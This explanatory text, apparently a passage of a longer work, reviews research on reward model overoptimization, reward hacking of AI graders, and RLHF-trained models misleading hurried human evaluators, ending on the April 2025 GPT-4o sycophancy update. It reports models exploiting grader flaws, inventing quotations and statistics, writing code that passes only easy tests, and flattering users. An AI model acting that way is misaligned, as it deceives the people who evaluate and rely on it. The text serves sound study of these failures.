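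Choosing or training for a higher score usually improves responses at first, but experiments in 2026 still find that continuing can make them worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model answer school mathematics problems many times and kept the answer with the highest score from a reward model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% when they chose from 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning questions, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The questions have known answers, so differences in raters' taste can't explain the fall. This is an example of *overoptimization*, in which a score keeps rising as it is optimized while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

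### Fitting scores to choices

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They showed paid labelers a post with two summaries, asked which was better, and collected about 65,000 choices. To make the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number, *r*, for any post and summary.

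The difference between two scores stands for a probability:

chance that a labeler prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When the reward model gives two summaries equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that the labeler will choose either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring summary's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. The loss for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the summary the labeler chose. If the model gave summary A a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over the whole set of choices.

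Labelers don't all choose alike. In this project they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A reward model trained without information about who made each choice learns something like the average preference. Its scores therefore barely reflect a taste that only one of many labelers has, but almost fully reflect an error that most of them make.

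The reward model also makes errors that people make less often, such as overvaluing length. On news articles, the larger of two reward models agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). Stiennon and colleagues then asked labelers to improve summaries of Reddit posts with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

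### Two ways to raise the score

The simpler method is *best-of-n*. The language model writes *n* responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This works like the earlier example of the author with sixteen drafts, and it doesn't change the language model.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely in future. Each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, so training can move a long way from the original. To limit this, developers often subtract a penalty from the score:

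r − λ log(π ÷ π₀)

Here π is the probability the current model gives to the response, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The *KL divergence* measures how far a model has moved. It is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of π ÷ π₀, and it is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it can be calculated without running the model. If *u* is the share of ordinary responses that score below the winner, then selection has made that winner n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this number over all winners gives

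KL = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

For n = 16 responses, the KL divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. Researchers often use its square root, *d*, which is about 1.35.

### Summaries that improved and then got worse

Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty to produce models at different distances from the starting point, then asked labelers to compare the models' summaries with those the original posters had written. With light optimization, labelers liked the summaries more. With stronger optimization, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less and less, and predicted preference eventually became anti-correlated with actual preference.

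The project's labelers rejected summaries that had been overoptimized against an early version of the reward model. Labelers from the same project had also made the choices that trained the reward model, so the summaries had become worse by the standards it was supposed to imitate, rather than by those of outsiders with different tastes.

How often a measure agrees with human labelers before optimization can be a poor guide to how often it agrees afterwards. ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained without human feedback. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

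### The overoptimization curves

Measuring such a decline precisely takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized responses against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

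The gain in the gold score, *R*, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures the initial real gain from optimization, and β measures how quickly that gain fades. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

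Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

The earlier example of picking the best draft fits the same formula. The held-out rater's gain was 0.3 times the approver's, or about 0.4d for any number of drafts, so α is about 0.4 and β is zero. The table compares this with a case where β is 0.1, which is also an invented number.

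| Drafts | d | Approver's gain | Held-out rater's gain, β = 0 | Held-out rater's gain, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.65 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.27 | 1.28 | 0.26 |

When β is zero, the transfer ratio is 0.30 in every row. When β is 0.1, the ratio drops from 0.20 with 16 drafts to 0.06 with 60,000. Someone who sees only the approver's score can't tell which value of β applies.

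Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on reward model size, so a larger reward model mainly delayed and raised the peak. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance.

The distance *d* is useful only for comparing runs of the same method. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n for the same increase in score. Changes that don't affect the score can also add distance. Gao and colleagues found the two methods much more alike when they compared them at equal scores from the small reward model, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

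Developers can also collect new labels during training and refit the reward model. If training covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds and each round starts a new curve, the total gain is

k × (d ÷ k) × (α − β log(d ÷ k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refitting therefore adds βd log k. Gao and colleagues point out that this can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, and that refitting does not affect the loss described by α.

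### Why the real gain can fall

In the sixteen-draft example, quality makes up a fixed fraction of the winner's lead on average, so more selection never lowers the real gain. Gao and colleagues prove the same for any score that is the sum of quality and independent error, if both are normally distributed.

Quality falls only if the reward model makes another kind of error, one that is small on ordinary responses and large on unusual ones. Length could cause such errors. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score length itself and keep adding points after extra length has stopped helping. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, call overoptimization a persistent challenge and list response length, formatting and emojis among the patterns that models exploit. The reward model stays fixed while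 training makes the language model's responses less like those the reward model learned to score.

Even very rare errors in a reward model can determine which response is selected. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. The chance that a batch contains at least one is 0.16% for 16 responses, 9.5% for 1,000 and 99.8% for 60,000. The flaw would hardly affect the results of an ordinary accuracy test on a few thousand random pairs, but choosing the highest-scoring response from the largest batch would yield a worthless one almost every time.

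Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a general bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of the best responses. One term of the bound shrinks roughly as 1/n, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The other grows as √n times the reward model's typical error on ordinary responses. This second term is a worst case, and a reward model whose errors are no larger on rare responses than on ordinary ones would do better.

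Yu and colleagues tested the explanation by penalizing unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers, treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual, and subtracted the error from the reward model's score. With 512 mathematics answers to choose from, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. Ignoring the score and choosing the most ordinary-looking answer gave 80.3%. Unusual answers were therefore the main problem here, but the reward model's score added very little to the improvement.

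### Tests with newer models

Later work partly supports these curves. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, with other language models judging which of two stories was better. They checked the results with a larger gold model that they had trained on readers' votes for stories on Reddit. In one run, the gold model's rating of the model being trained peaked at 803 and ended at 501. On the usual scale for such ratings, the gold model would prefer a story from the peak to one from the end about 85% of the time.

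Other runs were still close to their best ratings when training stopped. Weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model led to higher gold ratings over the range Raychev and colleagues tried, so a fall isn't inevitable within a normal amount of training. Larger judges also helped, as in the earlier results. With judges that gave verdicts without writing out any reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at 1,488 with a judge of its own size and at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

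The results differ more from Gao's on the effect of the trained model's size. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model gained less but peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. In the story experiment, with judges that wrote out their reasoning, the two smallest story-writing models peaked near the end of training, while the largest peaked less than a third of the way through. However, Raychev and colleagues counted training steps rather than measuring distance, and a larger model may move further in each step.

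Older and newer work both suggest that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test only weakly predicts how well it will work as an approver. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on existing stories at every size, but in seven of eight comparisons they produced a writer with a lower peak. One judge with 79.2% accuracy was a better trainer than a later version with 82.3%. The earlier *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that the rank correlation between accuracy and the eventual result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and that reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

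Training the reward model on more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment for best-of-n with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest gold score they could reach grew in line with √(log M), where *M* is the number of training comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the amount of optimization a reward model can support, measured by KL divergence, grows with log M. If developers optimize harder without collecting more comparisons, the gain will probably level off, and beyond that they risk overoptimization. For the smallest reward models, √(log M) and log M fitted the results about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than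 the slow growth.

None of these tests used people to judge the final responses. This matters in the story experiment, where 94% of the stories in one setting with a high gold rating opened with the same line. Raychev and colleagues then asked a different language model to compare stories from the two kinds of judge. In 42 of 80 cases, it preferred those that the gold model had favoured, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking. The gold model and the judges came from the same model family, so some of the high ratings may reflect an error they share.

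### One person's taste

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people actually want, because their setup treats the gold model's labels as correct by definition. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A rater fooled by this would approve, and so would a model that imitated the rater perfectly. Real quality could therefore stall or fall while the gold score is still rising.

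The curves also don't measure any one person's taste, since the gold model had learned from a group of labelers. A reward model trained on one person's choices could differ from that person, and that person could differ from everyone else. Gao's α and β describe only the first gap. We can infer that heavy optimization might produce work that even the person who supplied the choices would dislike, but not how much of an earlier, genuine gain other people would see.

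Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, come closer to measuring that. They took existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, gave more weight to the ones that a single rater had scored highly, and calculated how much better the other raters found the reweighted collection. For a small KL divergence, they show that the gain is approximately

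A√KL + B × KL

This has the same shape as Gao's curve for best-of-n, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A is √2 times the correlation between the single rater's scores and the others' scores, times the spread of the others' scores. With a correlation of 0.3 and a spread of 1, A is 0.42, close to the 0.4 in the drafts example. So for a given spread, the more the single rater agrees with the others, the faster the others' scores rise at first.

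B depends on how the other raters score the items that the one rater scored highest and lowest, which can't be determined from a correlation. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. For summaries, the other raters' average gain was 0.21 points, and the average prediction error was 0.017 points using both A and B and 0.031 using A alone.

But most of their tests stopped at a KL divergence of 0.10, and a few went up to 0.20, which is about what picking the better of two responses produces (0.19). Their results confirm that other people share part of the gain when someone optimizes gently for one rater's taste, but don't show whether that gain reverses with further optimization.

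Strong optimization can also exaggerate a rater's slight preference, sometimes until the model follows it almost every time. Suppose a rater chooses a reassuring answer over an equally good but blunter one 52% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives reassuring answers a lead of log(0.52 ÷ 0.48) = 0.08 points. Reinforcement learning that fully maximizes the penalized score multiplies the odds of a reassuring answer by e^(lead ÷ λ). If the penalty strength λ is 0.1 and the model started out giving the two kinds equally often, it will end up giving reassuring answers 69% of the time. If the rater had chosen the reassuring answer 66% of the time, the model would give one 99.9% of the time.

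Such a preference may not be stable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress or distress while rating could change which answers people choose, and that the reward model would learn the result as if it were a judgement of quality. Suppose the rater in the example has no preference on a normal day but picks the reassuring answer 70% of the time under strain. If a tenth of the choices come from strained days, the overall figure is 52%. If four fifths do, it is 66%. The recorded choices look the same as those of a calm rater who likes reassurance.

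If raters' states vary independently around normal, their effects are occasion noise and mostly cancel out over many choices. The effects don't cancel if most of the choices come from people under strain, even if each person's state is independent of the others'. Shared conditions such as a heavy workload may also make raters agree more, and a check based on agreement would then miss the bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a mechanism, five predictions and a plan for testing them, but no measurements. Most public evidence of strain among people who label data comes from those who screen harmful content rather than those who compare answers. The preference datasets available to researchers rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater had seen before, so they can't easily settle the matter. Asking the same raters to repeat some comparisons under better conditions would be a direct test.

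## Language models trained against a single AI grader

Developers can also do without a reward model and have an existing language model grade each answer. In *rubric-based training*, the grader receives a checklist, or rubric, for the question and marks each item as met or not met. The items carry different weights:

reward = weight of the items met ÷ weight of all items

Developers train language models against a single AI grader for medical advice, scientific explanations and other work where no program can check the answer. The grader is the overseer in this case, and it may judge about a million answers in one training run.

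Suppose the question is how to treat a sprained ankle. The checklist items are advice to rest it (weight 5), when to see a doctor and why (weight 3), and plain language (weight 2). An answer that meets the other two items but says only when to see a doctor, not why, should get 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. A careless grader credits the doctor item anyway and gives the answer 1.0.

GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model write several answers to the same question. It subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the answers above the average more likely. If a grader adds the same amount to every answer's reward, the extra has no effect because the average rises equally. But if a careless grader gives 1.0 both to an answer that explains why and to one that doesn't, training does not favor the explanation.

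### Credits that a panel rejected

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical or scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a panel of held-out raters. Every 25 training steps, the panel marked the model's answers to 300 test questions against the same checklists.

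The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited items, counted by weight, that all three panel members reject. An item is newly credited if it earns credit at one check that it didn't earn at the previous one.

| Grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
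| Strong | Medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader's first figure in medicine mostly reflects errors it made from the start. It wrongly credited 10% of all items in the original model's answers. Since those answers met fewer than a third of the items, roughly three in ten of its credits were already wrong.

The exploitation rate rose to 65% during training. It can rise simply because real improvements run out, and the panel's scores show that they did. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The grader's score kept rising, so its later gains were mostly errors. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

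The medical models were also tested on HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations. Physicians wrote its checklists, but another AI model applied them. The original model scored 0.214. Training against the weak grader raised this to 0.293 at step 200, but by step 450 the score had dropped to 0.277, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The weak grader's approval was therefore of some use, since training against it produced a final gain about 60% as large as training against the strong grader did.

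The weak grader's scores were highest at or near the end of training, so they did not indicate when to stop. A measure taken from the model itself was a better guide. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the checklist in its instructions, then compared the probability of those answers with and without the checklist. The two probabilities moved closer together as the model learned what checklists require. In every run, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

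Held-out scores fell further in a similar experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out rater. On a difficult part of HealthBench, the held-out score peaked at 31% near step 240 and then declined, while the grader's score rose to 72%. On a set of research questions, the held-out score fell by 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

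Yang and colleagues point out that a grader with a fixed bias would be too generous by the same amount throughout, so the two scores would still rise and fall together. The scores can diverge only if the grader's error grows as the answers change. Nearly all of the disagreement came from the grader giving too much credit. Leaving out a random half of each checklist at every training step made it harder for the model to rely on any one item, but the held-out score on the research questions still fell by 16 points.

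### The same kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrong credits from their four main runs by type. The weak grader made about seven times as many as the strong one, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. In 36% of the wrong credits, the grader gave full credit for part of a requirement, as in the ankle example. In 35%, it credited something that the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted something related to what the item asked for. These proportions barely changed during training.

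The two fail in similar ways, which suggests a shared error, a tendency to read requirements loosely. If training had mainly exploited one grader's quirks, we would expect their failures to differ.

However, the graders share this tendency to very different degrees. A held-out rater who reads more carefully than the approver can catch the approver's mistakes, while one who reads as loosely may approve many of the same answers. The exploitation rate counts only items that the whole panel rejected, so it leaves out mistakes that the panel also makes.

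The sorting may also make the graders look more alike than they are. GPT-5.4 described each mistake in one sentence, under instructions to leave out the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into categories. Two graders could therefore look alike because they made the same kind of mistake, even if they made it on different items. Both graders also came from OpenAI, so similar training could explain some of the resemblance.

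No person marked the trained models' answers, but Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and scientific experts on about 6,400 checklist verdicts, using answers from older models. On a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong grader 80 and the weak one about 75. Because the strong grader matched the experts as well as the panel members did, we can't tell how often the panel was wrong when it rejected some of the strong grader's new credits.

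More capable judges can also make the same errors as the judge used in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained against one small judge also scored very highly with larger judges it had not trained against, although its answers were no better.

When the correct answers to questions are known, a grader's approval can be checked against them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a language model answered school math problems and graded its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Over five rounds of training, the share of answers it passed rose to about 90%, while the share that was correct stayed flat.

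Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, separated the judge from the model being trained and tested 12 pairings of the two. In one, the judge accepted 57% of answers before training and 91% after, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points in any pairing. Short training runs may partly explain the small gains, since even when Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger of the two trained models improved by five points and the smaller one showed no clear gain.

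Wang's results also show that the choice of judge matters. Judges may share the same kinds of weakness but differ greatly in how far a model can exploit them. More accurate judges tended to be harder to fool. But even among three judges of similar size from different developers, the share of wrong answers they accepted by late in training, out of those they would originally have rejected, ranged from 37% to 85%.

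### When the checklist is the shared error

A grader can apply a checklist correctly and still reward worse answers if the checklist omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by asking the three panel models to compare answers from the original medical model and the one trained against the strong grader. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't.

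About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style, and about 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

| Rating without the checklist (1 to 7) | Original model | Trained model |
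|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without the checklist were told to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The size of the preference for the original model therefore depends partly on those instructions. The lower ratings for factual correctness are harder to dismiss, although AI models gave those too.

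The gap was smaller on HealthBench, where the physicians' checklists put more weight (22.5%) on avoiding faults. After training, the overall rating without a checklist fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench, compared with 1.02 points on the researchers' own medical questions.

A stronger grader reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When overall quality was judged without the checklist, the medical model trained against the weak grader lost 2.26 points, while the one trained against the strong grader lost 0.95. The science models lost 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

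A second grader who uses the same checklist won't reveal its omissions, because both graders will miss the same problems. To find those problems, a held-out rater has to judge the answer without the checklist, or someone has to check the answer's facts.

### Planting a preference in the grader

None of these experiments isolates rater-specific taste, because a real grader's preferences are mixed with its mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) solved this by adding a known preference to the reward. Its setup, CHERRL, gives each answer an ordinary checklist score from 0 to 1. A second AI judge then adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds one chosen feature in the answer.

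The features were certain words, polite closing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed structure. The bonus represents the grader's taste, and the checklist score is the score a grader without that taste would have given. Two of the researchers marked a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the checklist scores by 0.095 on average.

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks, with one planted preference in each run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the preference. The total reward kept rising while the checklist score levelled off or fell.

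The table gives the training step at which the feature became common among top-scoring answers and the bonus clearly raised the average reward. The last column compares the trained model with the original on a separate test, HealthBench for medicine and IFBench for instructions.

| Task | Planted preference | Step when exploitation began | Odds ratio | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
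| Medicine | Polite closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | +0.4 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | +1.6 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | −4.4 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | 301 | 0.86 | −4.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | −6.7 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | −8.0 |
| Medicine | Fixed structure | Never | – | – |
| Instructions | Polite closing phrases | Never | – | – |

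Without any planted preference, training raised the test scores by 4.6 points in medicine and 1.6 in instruction following. All six planted preferences that the model exploited led to worse results than training without one, and four left the model worse than before training. These runs are the clearest evidence that optimization can favor one grader's peculiarity at the expense of quality.

The odds ratio shows whether the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones early in training, before the model began to exploit it. At a ratio of 0.53, for example, if 20% of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise, about 12% of successful ones would.

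The two self-praise preferences had the lowest odds ratios, and the model took longest to exploit them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature which often accompanies good answers becomes more common as training favors those answers, while one that accompanies poor answers has to overcome their lower scores. If so, a grader's preference would be easiest to exploit when it favors a feature that good answers often have.

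Six runs are too few to establish this, and some of the researchers' other results don't fit it. They repeated two runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Both times, the fixed structure in the instruction tasks had a higher odds ratio than the chosen words in the medical answers, but the model took much longer to exploit it (316 steps versus 133, and 262 versus 70). Another difference between the tasks may explain the delay.

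The model may exploit a preference more readily when it can easily produce the preferred feature. When Wang and colleagues asked for each feature directly, the model produced the fixed structure only 66% of the time, and the other features at least 95% of the time. The structure also spread slowly, even after exploitation had begun. The researchers suspect that the model never exploited two of the preferences because the features were too rare in that kind of answer for it to come across the bonus often enough.

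In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) support this explanation using flaws that real graders already had. They trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven different graders. The model almost never produced the flawed answers they wanted to study by itself, so they first taught it to produce them at various rates. For each type of flawed answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the grader wrongly accepted it.

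In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest product, but that flaw was the one the grader accepted most often in only six of them. Knowing a grader's biases is therefore not enough to predict which one training will amplify, because that also depends on what the model tends to write.

These experiments are weaker evidence of how often ordinary training amplifies a grader's preference. The bonus of 0.5 was half the range of the checklist score, and a real grader's preference may be much weaker and less consistent. A smaller bonus of 0.3 only delayed exploitation in the two runs that tested it, but nobody tried a very small one. When Lyu and colleagues didn't teach the model the flawed answers beforehand, it exploited none of them within 300 steps.

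In the main runs, Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. This follows from how GRPO compares answers within a group, which gives a wrongly accepted answer the most influence where good answers are rare. If the grader accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer is 1.6 standard deviations above the group's average and training reinforces it strongly, compared with only 0.5 above if the grader accepts six.

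## Language models trained on human approval

An AI grader's mistakes would matter less if people noticed them when reading the finished answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do. They trained two small language models, long since surpassed by newer ones, on tasks with known correct answers. They then paid people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

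In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Other people, working without a time limit, had already established the correct answers. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on test cases they wrote. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests per problem.

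Wen and colleagues trained their models with automatic rewards that stood in for human judgement. They trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model fitted to chatbot users' preferences on all kinds of questions, and the other with a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions. For programs, they gave the reward for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

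| Task and basis of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three setups. If we assume it didn't change at all, we can calculate how many of the extra approvals went to wrong answers, because each extra approval of a wrong answer adds an error and each extra approval of a right answer removes one. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and errors by 14.4, so practically all of the extra approvals went to programs that didn't work. With the general reward, 8.4 of the 9.4 points went to wrong answers. With the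 other reading reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, while approvals of right answers fell by 4.8. Evaluators in that setup were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain these results. The programming evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

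The trained reading model became better at inventing quotations and statistics that seemed to support its answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but survived simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests, while the original model's program failed the first one. On the official tests, the original model's program passed 58.3% and the trained model's passed only 26.8%.

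As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with correctness as the reward. These models gave more correct answers, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. Evaluators also accepted their wrong answers much less often than wrong answers from the models trained on the stand-in rewards. Wrong answers had therefore become more convincing because of flaws in those rewards, not because of optimization itself. In the reading task, the correctness reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators were often left unsure. A developer who compared the models by their gains in approval would have preferred those trained on the stand-in rewards, even though their wrong answers were more likely to be accepted.

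### Whose errors the models learned

The evaluators were held-out raters, since they supplied none of the rewards. In most of the earlier cases, such raters saw a smaller gain than the approver did, and the gap served as a warning. Here the evaluators also reported an improvement, though none had happened. The models can't have learned the tastes of evaluators whose verdicts they never received, so they must have learned to exploit weaknesses common to people who judge in a hurry.

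Two evaluators' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63, but an evaluator's verdict correlated with correctness at only 0.49. If the verdicts had only correctness in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. Some of the additional agreement may be reasonable, since a program that fails one test is better than one that fails thirty, though both count as wrong. But much of it is probably shared error. Passing the two easy tests correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, so it predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did.

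A second student with the same ten minutes would therefore probably have approved many of the same faulty programs. In Barnett's study, by contrast, some reviewers wanted citations to their own work, which another reviewer would have no reason to want.

People with more time or knowledge may catch errors that hurried evaluators miss. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 12 chatbot responses with factual claims and found errors in nine. Two users had picked the option with the most mistakes, but a user with expertise in Italian comics questioned the chatbot until it made something up. These are only a few conversations, but they suggest that which errors go unnoticed depends on what the user knows.

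### Could the models have learned to be right?

The reading experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut each passage to about a tenth of its usual length before giving it to the model. According to a language model they used as a checker, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage. The model being trained could therefore only guess and argue, and the reward could only reflect how good the argument sounded.

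Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward and a newer model, gave both the model and its judge the full passage, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The improvement with full passages is the clearest example here of optimization for human approval making answers more correct, since the reward still came from people's preferences. However, nobody asked people to judge the new answers, so we don't know whether human approval rose along with accuracy.

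*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long text. This fairly describes some human raters, but it doesn't explain why a model should have to answer questions about text it hasn't seen. The evaluators did have the passage, and they still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment therefore shows that arguments optimized without access to the evidence can mislead people who have the evidence but little time, but not how often this happens when the model could have found the right answer.

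The programming result is less vulnerable to criticism. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to check. But the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect. They didn't repeat the human evaluations for either task. Someone would need to repeat them with current models and complete inputs, ideally with both hurried and unhurried evaluators.

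### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a weakness shared by many users affected OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

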